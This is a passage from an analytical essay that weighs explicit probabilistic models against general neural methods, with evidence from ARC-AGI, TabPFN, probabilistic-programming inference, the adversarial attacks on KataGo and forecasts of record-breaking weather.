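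No published test appears to compare such a network with NET-VISA on the same global data. NET-VISA's success is therefore good evidence that a readable probabilistic model can handle a serious practical task and improve on an older hand-built program. It is weaker evidence about premise 1, because the program it is replacing wasn't a general method.

### Learning a game in 10,000 steps

*AXIOM* (2025), by Conor Heins and colleagues at the company VERSES, tests an explicit Bayesian learner against deep reinforcement learning. AXIOM divides each video frame into objects with a position, colour and shape, then groups similar objects into types. It describes their movement using a library of simple patterns, such as falling or moving steadily left. It also learns what tends to change an object's pattern, for example that a ball reverses direction when it touches a paddle. If its existing patterns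 explain a new frame badly, it adds another, and it periodically merges those it can simplify. To choose an action, it simulates several sequences of moves and favours those it predicts will bring reward or useful information.

Heins and colleagues gave AXIOM and two neural systems 10,000 steps in each of ten games. AXIOM's average total reward matched or exceeded theirs in every game. It used fewer than two million parameters, compared with about 420 million for DreamerV3, the larger of the two neural systems.

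The games were very simple, though. The same team designed them, with a handful of single-coloured objects on a plain background. In one, the player catches falling fruit, and in another, crosses a road. AXIOM's assumption that the world consists of separate objects with simple movements is almost exactly true in these games. When the team changed the objects' colours partway through, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, unless it identified them by shape alone. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that AXIOM's basic assumptions were engineered by people, not discovered by AXIOM.

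Neural systems have also come to need much less practice on harder games. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Max Schwarzer and colleagues trained the other network in AXIOM's comparison for 100,000 steps on each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. It did about as well as people overall. Lake and Tenenbaum had criticised a network that needed 924 hours, so general methods cut the practice needed by a factor of several hundred in eight years. AXIOM showed a clear advantage at 10,000 steps in a world that fits its assumptions, but the paper includes no Atari tests.

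### Puzzles with a few examples

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle usually shows two to four pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule linking each pair and apply it to another grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to move each object until it hits a wall.

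A hand-built program by Johan Sokrates Wind won the first contest, in 2020. He wrote a collection of operations on pictures, such as cropping, mirroring and filling, and had the computer search for combinations that turned every example input into its output. At the time, language models solved almost none of the puzzles. The puzzles seemed to be the sort of task in which explicit programs had an advantage.

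| System | Year | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind's program search | 2020 | about 20% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 2024 | 5% |
| Winner of the 2024 contest | 2024 | 53.5% |
| Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 2024 | 75.7% |
| The same with 172 times the computation | 2024 | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% |

The scores come from different hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall change is far too large for the different puzzle sets to explain. The 2024 contest winner was a language model that trained further on each puzzle's examples before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified Gemini's score at a cost of 52 cents a puzzle.

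Explicit programs still contributed to this progress by generating practice examples for networks. Michael Hodel wrote a program for each of the 400 public training puzzles that produces unlimited new examples of it, and the 2024 winners used these programs. OpenAI also included public puzzles in o3's training data. A solver that gets only three examples of a new puzzle may therefore have already practised on a huge number of related ones. Some developers instead had language models write a program to solve each puzzle. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues found that this worked better for precise calculations, while answering directly worked better for puzzles that depend on vague visual impressions.

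The foundation has twice replaced the test with a harder one. Leading models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in March 2025, and less than a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with hidden rules, gives the solver no worked examples. People can solve every game. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. Over six years, general models went from solving almost none of Chollet's puzzles to holding a large lead on them.

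### Networks trained on invented tables

Much practical data consists of small tables, such as the records of 500 patients with a column for who recovered. For years the best methods for such tables combined many decision trees, and large neural networks did badly because each table was too small. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues at the University of Freiburg solved this problem by training a network on computer-generated tables.

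Their system, TabPFN, learns from tables made in five steps:

1. Draw a random diagram of causes and effects, with simple diagrams more likely than complicated ones.
2. Give each connection a random mathematical function and some noise.
3. Send random numbers through the diagram to produce each row of the table.
4. Choose some of the variables as columns, and one as the answer to predict.
5. Hide the answer in some of the rows, and train the network to fill it in from the rest of the table.

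After training on about a hundred million such tables, the network takes a real table and fills in the missing answers in a single pass. Its parameters don't change, because the rows with known answers are part of its input.

The training makes the network imitate Bayesian inference, as a smaller case shows. Suppose half of all coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%, and we generate many sequences of three tosses, each with one randomly chosen coin. About 34% of the sequences start with two heads, and 26% have three heads. So after two heads, the next toss is heads in 26 ÷ 34, or about 76%, of cases. A network trained to predict the third toss as accurately as possible will therefore give heads a probability of 76%. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because two heads raise the probability of the heads-heavy coin to 94%. The two types of coin are specified only in the program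 that generates the training data, so that program is the prior. This technique is called amortised inference, and Bengio's Scientist AI relies on it.

The first version of TabPFN, in 2022, could handle about 1,000 rows. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann and colleagues report results on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN classified more accurately in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. The version that followed in November 2025 accepts 50,000 rows. TabICL, a rival also trained on invented tables, can process half a million. These systems began with tables where data are scarcest and have since been extended to larger ones, the reverse of the usual direction.

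Either side could count TabPFN as a success. It uses a standard type of network, and developers have improved it by training larger versions on more tables, so it looks like a general method. But people chose the causal diagrams used to generate its synthetic training tables, the preference for simple diagrams, and the kinds of noise and missing values. *The Illusion of Replacement* attributes TabPFN's inductive bias mainly to these synthetic tasks rather than to its architecture. Human assumptions enter through the training data, as they do with Hodel's puzzle generators and the earthquake network that McBrearty and Beroza trained on simulated earthquakes.

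For Russell, the move sacrifices transparency. The table generator is a readable probabilistic program, but the network that makes the predictions is as opaque as any other. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction can't trace it to a line of code. Changing the prior requires editing the generator and retraining the network. And if a real table comes from a process unlike anything in the generator, the network may give a bad answer without warning.

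### Forecasting short series

Forecasters often have to predict next month's sales from only three or four years of monthly figures. Traditional methods suit this task because they estimate only a few numbers from the data. In the simplest version of exponential smoothing, the new forecast is a weighted average of the latest value and the previous forecast. If the weight on the latest value is 0.3, the previous forecast was 100 and actual sales were 120, the new forecast is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, and a person can inspect each part.

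Hand-specified forecasting methods stayed competitive for a long time. In 2018, Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues ran M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 time series. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat a simple average of three exponential smoothing methods. The winner, by Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was almost 10% more accurate than that average. Smyl fitted the smoothing to each series separately and used the network to learn what the series had in common.

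Pretrained forecasters take the second idea much further. *Chronos* (2024), by Abdul Fatir Ansari and colleagues at Amazon, describes a language-model architecture trained on many collections of time series. The model divides values into about 4,000 bands and predicts the next band much as a language model predicts the next word. On collections it had never trained on, it was about as accurate as networks trained specifically for them, and sometimes more so. The training data also included artificial series that combined trends, cycles and smooth random curves, and the results were best when these made up about a tenth of the data.

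TabPFN can also forecast time series. Shi Bin Hoo and colleagues at Freiburg turned each series into a table, with columns for the date and details such as the month or day of the week. TabPFN has only 11 million parameters and had never trained on a real time series, but it matched or slightly beat the largest Chronos model, which has 65 times as many parameters. Exponential smoothing is still useful because it takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it can no longer be called the most accurate choice for short series in general.

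Networks pretrained on text have a weaker record in forecasting. *The Illusion of Replacement* describes a study in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. Without it, the systems were much smaller, forecast as well or better, and trained and ran up to a thousand times faster. General forecasters benefit instead from training on other time series, real or synthetic.

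### Where specialised models still win

*The Illusion of Replacement*, a recent review by Kiyan Rezaee, examines whether language models can replace specialised ones. It covers 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, molecules and proteins. Rezaee found that language models are competitive when there are extremely few examples, in some symbolic tasks, and for networks of facts that come with written descriptions. For instance, a language model called TabLLM came close to the best tree methods when each table had only a handful of labelled rows. The column names help because a model trained on medical text has already learned something about how "age" relates to "heart disease".

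That result counts against the claim that scarce data favour explicit models, but some of these successes may be misleading. Rezaee cites work by Bordt and colleagues, who found that certain language models had probably memorised popular test tables, which would let them do well on those tables with few examples.

Specialised models did better whenever the task depended on structure that text represents badly. Fatemi and colleagues tested a language model on questions about graphs, which are sets of points with connections between them. Changing only how they wrote the graph as text changed the model's accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. A network designed for graphs gives the same answer whatever order the connections are listed in. In chemistry, language models tracked rings and branches poorly when molecules were written as strings of letters, so researchers connected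 the models to graph-based tools. Researchers working on proteins and on tables independently adopted the same kind of fix. Rezaee concludes that specialisation is still present, but in a different place.

Rezaee's conclusion needs some care in this debate. One person selected the papers, and his choices agreed only moderately with a second rater's on a sample. Rezaee's test is also stricter than the objection's. If a language model writes a program or calls a specialised tool, he doesn't count that as replacing the specialised model, because the calculation happens elsewhere, but somebody who only wants the most accurate answer may not care. And the specialised networks that win in his review have useful symmetries built in, but most aren't readable models of the kind Russell wants. They support Brooks's point about the human design in successful networks more than they support well-founded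 AI.

Correct concepts are still valuable when people have to decide which data to collect. Davies and Sankar connect their theory of the farmer and his fertilisers to a field experiment in Uganda, in which some farmers received only data and others also received the concepts needed to interpret the data. The farmers with the concepts made more profitable decisions. This is evidence about people, but pretraining won't always make up for this kind of scarcity, because a network can draw on related cases only if somebody has recorded or simulated them.

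Simulating data requires a model. If people can write a good probabilistic program for some domain, they can run it forwards to produce unlimited training data, and a network can then learn to imitate the program's posterior. For example, NET-VISA's model of earthquakes could generate the data to train a network that competes with NET-VISA. A general method could therefore take over answering questions in almost any field where an explicit model works well, but people or machines would still have to write the model.

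The explicit version would keep some practical advantages. The treaty organisation has been able to re-estimate many of NET-VISA's probabilities every week from the previous 60 days of reviewed events. If a station becomes noisier, the model's false detection rate for that station goes up and the rest of the model stays the same. A neural network would adapt as easily only if its simulated training data had included stations that fail in the same way.

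## Whether probabilistic inference improves with more computation

Sutton's lesson favours methods that turn extra computation into better results. Explicit probabilistic models can use a lot of computation, because exact inference in a large model is usually impossible and every approximation improves with more computation. If the improvement were steady, cheaper computers would help Russell's designs too, and the lesson would no longer count against them. How much extra computation helps depends on the inference algorithm and on whether the computation is used to answer questions with a given model or to find a better model.

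### What ten times the computation buys

The simplest general method of inference is *importance sampling*. A program guesses the hidden causes at random, often from the prior, then gives each guess a weight according to how well it explains the data. Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis worked out how many guesses this takes. As Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove, the number is roughly e^D, where D measures how far the guesses are from the posterior:

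D = average of ln(posterior probability ÷ probability of guessing it)

The average is over answers drawn from the posterior. The result holds when this logarithm usually stays close to its average, which is common in large problems.

Suppose that a radar screen shows 54 doubtful blips, each of which is either an aircraft or noise. The program guesses "aircraft" half the time for each blip, but the data make it 90% probable, independently of the other blips. Each blip then adds

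0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.37

to D, for a total of about 20. Since e^20 is about 5 × 10⁸, the program needs around 500 million guesses, though here the true number could be a hundred times larger or smaller. Ten times the computation allows D to rise by only 2.3, which covers six more blips.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that with far fewer than e^D guesses, the usual form of the method can assign a probability of exactly 1 to something very improbable. They also warn that the variation among the guesses, a common check on the result, does not reliably show whether there have been enough guesses.

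A few guesses can be enough even when the number of possible answers is huge. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider paths from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner that only go up or right. A 100 by 100 grid has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ such paths. If a program tosses a coin at each step until it reaches an edge, its paths are so similar to paths chosen uniformly at random that on the order of ten guesses are enough. Better guesses can therefore help far more than faster hardware.

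### Reaching the posterior in stages

*Sequential Monte Carlo* replaces one large jump from guesses to posterior with many small ones:

1. Start with a population of guesses, called particles.
2. Take a small step towards the posterior, for example by adding one piece of evidence, and weight the particles by how well they fit.
3. Copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights.
4. Change the copies slightly at random so that they don't all stay the same, and go back to step 2.

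With the radar screen, the program can consider one blip at a time. *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (2020) gives a formula for the error in the estimated probability of the data. With N particles and T steps, the variance relative to the true value is

(1 + δ/N)^T − 1

where δ measures how much the distribution changes at each step. It is 0.64 for each blip in this example. With 3,500 particles and 54 steps, the variance is about 0.01, so the estimate is typically off by 10%.

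| Blips | Guesses in one jump | Particles × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 5 × 10⁸ | 190,000 |
| 108 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 760,000 |

Doubling the number of blips roughly squares the computation needed for importance sampling, but only quadruples it for the staged method. With a hundred times the computation, the staged method would therefore handle ten times as many blips. This is much closer to what Sutton asks of a general method.

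The blips are an easy case because they don't affect each other. The formula assumes that the particles spread out perfectly at every stage, which real problems seldom allow. *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions* (2022) points out that good intermediate stages are hard to find. A common choice, annealing, starts with a flattened version of the posterior and gradually sharpens it. This can fail even when the posterior is made up of only two bell curves of different widths.

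For example, suppose two equally probable explanations each have ten unknown quantities, and one fixes every quantity ten times as precisely as the other. Halfway through the annealing, only about one particle in 100,000 represents the more precise explanation. A program with 3,500 particles will probably have lost that explanation by then, and the loss can't be detected from the remaining particles.

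Another way to reduce D is to learn better guesses. If a neural network, given the screen, guesses "aircraft" 80% of the time instead of 50%, D falls from 20 to 2, and e² is about 7. This is the amortised inference described earlier, except that the explicit model now weights the answers the network proposes. Errors in the network therefore slow inference down but don't bias the result in the long run, unless there is an answer the network never proposes. For Russell this is an attractive use of deep learning, since the opaque part of the system makes inference faster without determining what is probable.

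### Inference on graphics processors

Particles suit graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks, because a GPU can run the same calculation on thousands of particles at once. *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot et al., 2026) describes GenJAX, a probabilistic programming language built for this. A programmer writes the model and inference method for one particle, and GenJAX turns them into code for many. GenJAX builds on JAX, Google's software for numerical computing on such chips.

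In one benchmark, programs used 2,000 samples to estimate the bias of a coin from 50 tosses. GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds, compared with 0.105 for code written by hand in JAX and 0.151 for NumPyro, a rival language. In a curve-fitting problem, adding particles took almost no extra time until the GPU approached its limit, somewhere between 100,000 and a million particles.

A harder test used Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its eight neighbours. The program was given a board of about a million cells and had to find an earlier board that could have produced it. There are too many possible boards to try them all. Cells that aren't neighbours can change at the same time, so the program updated large groups together. After 500 rounds, which took 2.8 seconds on a consumer GPU, its answer reproduced about 93% of the cells.

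Becker and colleagues also had a simulated robot work out its position from noisy distances to the walls. One program used 200 particles and guessed each new position from the robot's expected movement. Another used five particles, but first tested a grid of positions against the measurements and guessed near the best one. The program with five particles was faster and more accurate. This agrees with the e^D calculation, but the improvement came from a person designing a better method for this problem. Sutton would say that this kind of help doesn't scale, although testing a grid of possibilities is itself a simple form of search.

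GPUs are less suited to programs whose structure depends on random choices. GenJAX requires the number of repetitions in a loop to be fixed before the program runs, and when a program chooses between two branches, GenJAX computes both and discards one. These constraints are awkward for a model with an unknown number of aircraft, a feature Russell considers essential. The programmer can reserve space for a maximum number of aircraft, but the GPU then does computations for the unused spaces too.

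Recent MIT theses address this problem. *Probabilistic Programming over Heterogeneous Language and Hardware Targets* (Rojas Collins, 2025) lets different parts of a program run on an ordinary processor and a GPU. This cut inference time from over an hour to seconds in a model that sorts data into clusters without fixing their number in advance. *Probabilistic Programming with Low-Level, High-Performance GPU Programmable Inference* (Chung, 2025) gives programmers direct control of the GPU. Chung's system ran one standard method up to 5.7 times as fast as software based on JAX, and handled up to six times as many clusters as existing systems. Loula Guimarães de Campos reports Bayesian models of tables with hundreds of millions of rows. These gains are large, but most come from using hardware properly for the first time, which nobody can repeat every few years.

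### Faster answers from a wrong model

Faster inference brings a program closer to the exact posterior of its model, but if the model is misspecified, that posterior is wrong. For example, the original radar program would not find a third aircraft even with a billion particles.

Becker and colleagues show the difference in their curve-fitting problem, after adding a few points that don't belong to the curve:

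| Model | Inference method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every point follows the curve | Importance sampling | Confident but wrong curve |
| Some points may be outliers | Importance sampling, 100,000 particles | Vague, with many poor curves |
| Some points may be outliers | A method designed for this model | Accurate curve, outliers identified |

The better model made inference harder, because the program now had to decide whether each point was an outlier. More computation did not help the simple model, and 100,000 particles were not enough for the better one. The researchers solved the problem by changing both the model and the algorithm.

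Structure learning could use computation to fix such errors without human help. The program compares models by calculating how probable each one makes the data, averaged over the model's unknown quantities, so it has to run inference for every model it considers. Fast inference therefore matters more here than for a fixed model. If evaluating a model takes an hour, a computer can try 24 a day, but if it takes four seconds, the computer can try 21,600. The clustering program is a small example of structure learning, since the number of clusters is part of the model's structure.

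The number of possible structures grows much faster than computers improve. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ diagrams of cause and effect. A program can't try them all, so it again depends on good guesses. Language models could supply these, as holders of the third view propose, and the program would then use the explicit model's probabilities to choose which guesses to keep. Extra computation could then improve the model as well as the answers, as the reply to Sutton requires. But the published results on GPUs are mostly about inference in models that people wrote.

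### Probabilistic circuits

Probabilistic circuits avoid sampling. A circuit is a large network of additions and multiplications in which every value is a probability. Multiplication combines separate groups of variables, and addition takes a weighted average of alternatives. These restrictions let a computer calculate exact probabilities in one pass, even for questions the circuit wasn't trained to answer.

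Better software has made circuits much faster to train. Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, report that their system, PyJuice, trains large circuits 10 to 100 times as fast as earlier systems. *Speeding up Log-Sum-Exp* (2026) describes GPU code that speeds up inference by a further factor of about 1.7.

The closest thing to a neural scaling curve for explicit probabilistic inference comes from Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*. They returned to the hidden Markov model, which is one kind of circuit, and used it to predict text one letter at a time. An ordinary hidden Markov model with h hidden states needs about h² operations per letter, because any state can follow any other. They replaced the full table of transitions with a product of much sparser ones. With 524,288 states, their main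 version needs about 360 times fewer operations than a full table would. A sparser version gave these results, where fewer bits mean better predictions:

| Hidden states | Operations per letter | Bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.2 million | 2.14 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 million | 2.01 |
| 16,384 | 1.2 million | 1.90 |
| 32,768 | 3.1 million | 1.81 |

A probabilistic model can improve steadily with computation. The main version, with 524,288 states, reached 1.57 bits, compared with 1.69 for the best ordinary hidden Markov model and at most 1.47 for a neural diffusion model. It did worse on a larger test with a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces, where it was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 190 equally likely pieces, compared with about 40 for the diffusion model. For images, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary circuits soon stopped improving, while the sparse ones kept improving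 but still did worse than neural networks.

Part of the reason is the structure that makes exact inference possible. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with transformers on invented sequences, with related symbols next to each other in some and far apart in others. The order in which a circuit combines variables is fixed in advance, while a transformer can vary it with each input. When the circuit's order suited the data, its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 24 symbols, compared with 20 for the transformer. When it didn't, the circuit's figure rose to more than 500.

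Zhao and colleagues also found that circuits have trouble making sharp predictions because they average probabilities. Changing only this last step let a hidden Markov model match a small transformer on one collection of text, but not on a larger one. They prove that circuits with more flexible arrangements can represent more, but the one they trained on real text did barely better than a circuit with a fixed arrangement.

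Circuits are also a poor substitute for the models Russell has in mind. Nobody chose the meaning of half a million hidden states, and people can't read them any more easily than a neural network's parameters. Circuits show that probabilities can still be computed exactly at scale, but they don't show that a model's variables can stay readable.

### MIT's scaling roadmap

ProbComp (2026), the MIT project behind GenJAX, says it is pursuing "an analogous scaling roadmap" to that of large neural models. Engineers would write part of the source code, the system would learn part from data, and another part would come from descriptions in ordinary language. The plan's emphasis on structure learning directly addresses the problem of misspecified models.

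The project says its software needs about 20 times fewer lines of code than expert handwritten programs and runs at least as fast. It also says the special chips it has been developing since 2008 can be 100 to 10,000 times as power-efficient for this kind of work. Its announcement gives no measurements to support these figures.

Even if the highest figure is right, the benefit depends on the algorithm. In the radar example, importance sampling with 10,000 times the computation could handle only about 25 more blips, while the staged method could handle a hundred times as many as before. A faster chip helps little when the computation an algorithm needs grows exponentially, so the roadmap depends at least as much on better proposals and structure learning as on hardware.

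Neural scaling laws let developers predict how performance will improve with more data, computation and parameters, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). No published curve appears to do this for a probabilistic programming system on a realistic task. GenJAX's results include accuracy against the number of particles, but only for a fixed model, where accuracy stops improving once inference is nearly exact. The circuit curves measure real predictive performance, but they cover a narrower kind of model and show it performing worse than neural networks. MIT's roadmap may be feasible, but it doesn't yet have the kind of evidence that persuaded companies to spend billions on larger neural networks.

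### Whether the contest was unequal

Supporters of explicit models can reply that this evidence is missing because hardware and money went to neural networks. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) makes the general argument that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hardware once held back neural networks too. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications that networks need, and the popular AI languages, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logic. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games, suited networks very well. Hooker mentions a Google system from 2012 that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two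 processor cores and four GPUs.

She thinks the problem has since got worse for other ideas. Developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so companies design chips for methods that already make money. Her example is capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for matrix multiplication. She doesn't discuss probabilistic programming in the essay, but programs with random branches and changing numbers of objects seem to have a similar problem.

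The argument has some force. Probabilistic programming got good GPU software much later than neural networks did, and the reduction of hour-long jobs to seconds suggests that earlier comparisons understated what probabilistic programming could do. But neural networks had their breakthrough on chips not designed for them, before they received most of their funding. Hidden Markov models had decades of funding and attention in speech recognition and still lost to neural networks. Faster chips also would not fix circuits that fail because they combine the wrong variables first.

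Sutton could also accept Hooker's history without giving up his conclusion. He advises using methods that benefit from the computation people can buy, regardless of why it became cheap. The hardware lottery matters more for the forecast in premise 2, since a different kind of chip could change which methods benefit.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Counting arithmetic operations instead of hours removes part of the difficulty, because a method isn't penalised for running slowly on an unsuitable chip. The comparison also has to cover several scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A test at the lower level alone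 would have greatly understated the transformer's advantage at the higher one.

A fair test could give a neural network and a system that learns the structure of an explicit model the same data and three computing budgets, each a hundred times the last. Nobody could edit the explicit model between budgets, so any improvement would come from computation. If its error fell as fast per operation as the network's, unsuitable hardware would be a good explanation for its current lag, and special chips might let it catch up. If its error fell more slowly, better chips would only delay the point at which the network became more accurate. The test couldn't correct for the years that thousands of engineers have spent tuning neural networks, but it would cost far less than designing a chip.

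## Whether a safety-critical system must match the most capable one

Premise 4 of the objection is that people will not use a design that lags in capability where it matters. In most of the evidence so far, capability is an average, such as an error rate over a test set or a rating over many games. Someone who runs a power station or a storm-warning service cares more about rare failures, and an average gives little information about those.

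Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses. It has a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-case test without a disaster, so it will usually look as safe as a system that fails once in a million uses. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million cases in a row without a failure. Even then, this assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. But an attacker can search for the one case in 10,000 and repeat it, and a warming climate produces weather that no past test contained.

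### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and it plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's play in any position, but had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary began by playing at random, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it on to stronger versions as it began to win, then let KataGo search further ahead.

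The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a hand-written rule against such passes. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the protected program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training this second adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

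The ring strategy won 97% of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo that examined about 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the strategy still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

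The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single scale of playing strength can rank them all, although premise 4 assumes that people can rank systems on such a scale.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose. Russell told the US Senate that "an average human player" could do this. That understates Pelrine's skill, but other people have since used the strategy against several leading programs.

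### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions that contained such rings as the starting point for a small share of the program's practice games. Within months, the original adversary lost all 50 games in one test. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the repaired program, using a slightly different version of the same strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table gives results with KataGo, or a similar program, examining 65,536 positions per move:

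| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-written ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test whether convolution, which has a built-in emphasis on neighbouring points, had caused the weakness. The transformer had it too, so they suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore strategies it would not choose. They also found a new weakness in the version trained on ring positions, which needlessly gave away two stones and so let the adversary revive a dead group.

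Russell concludes that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory", because they may fail in situations unlike their training data. A defender of general methods can reply that this is one weakness in one kind of program, and that more training may reduce it. The study of defences partly supports this reply. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and the defences increased the computation needed for new attacks. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find attacks would allow much broader training. Still, KataGo had not reliably learned something that a person can easily explain to a beginner.

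The evidence for explicit design is also limited. The hand-written rule against early passing worked in every game, and it is easy to see why, but it did not protect against the ring attack. Nobody has written a readable method of judging Go positions that comes close to KataGo's. A program that relied on such a method might resist the adversary, but it would lose to every professional.

### Forecasting record-breaking weather

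In weather forecasting, general methods compete with an explicit model, and rare failures can kill people. Traditional forecasts come from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, which a computer solves step by step from the current weather. The model's variables stand for definite things, as Russell wants, though it is not a probabilistic program. To estimate probabilities, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions and call the set of runs an *ensemble*.

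The learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, and they produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run one alongside its physics-based model since February 2025.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares leading learned models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models were usually more accurate on all the weather of 2020. The paper then compares the forecasts only on records, meaning temperatures or wind speeds beyond anything in the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the learned models' training period. There were about 163,000 heat records in 2020, counting each place and time separately.

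For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than the learned models at almost every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few heat records and underestimated their temperatures, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Max Welling warned about this problem with extrapolation in his reply to Sutton. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* quotes Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, who called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models "too quickly".

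Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The learned models in that comparison give a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, so their best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and there is a 70% chance of 35°C and a 30% chance of 41°C. The average is 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 41 = 36.8°C, so the model does not forecast a record, even if it has estimated both chances perfectly. A single physics-based run produces one possible outcome, so it would show a record about three times in ten.

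Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, using two learned models that produce many possible outcomes. They tested heat forecasts over land in 2022, and included a version of the physics ensemble with a statistical correction based on its past errors:

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Observed records per predicted record |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
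| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 (learned) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

A figure of 1 in the last column means the ensemble predicted the right number of records. The learned ensembles were close to 1, while the physics-based one predicted too few records and its corrected version too many. The learned ensembles were also 21% and 24% better than the physics-based one at forecasting heat records three days ahead, on a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

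This study covers one variable in one year, and its ranking depends on what counts as the true weather. Scientists reconstruct past weather on a grid because thermometers don't cover the whole planet. Two standard reconstructions of 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, but share only 317,000. The learned ensembles clearly beat the physics-based one on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. Checked against weather stations, the learned ensembles missed 50–52% of records entirely, while the physics-based one missed 62–63%.

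*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) traces the conflicting results to similar choices, including how each study defines an extreme. The evidence on tropical cyclones also increasingly favours learned models. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, report that such models track cyclones well but greatly underestimate their strength, and that a simple correction that needs little compute made one competitive with the best operational forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that the operational learned models it tested improved on the physics ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. So the claim that learned models fail on extreme weather is weaker than it was in April 2026, when the study of records came out.

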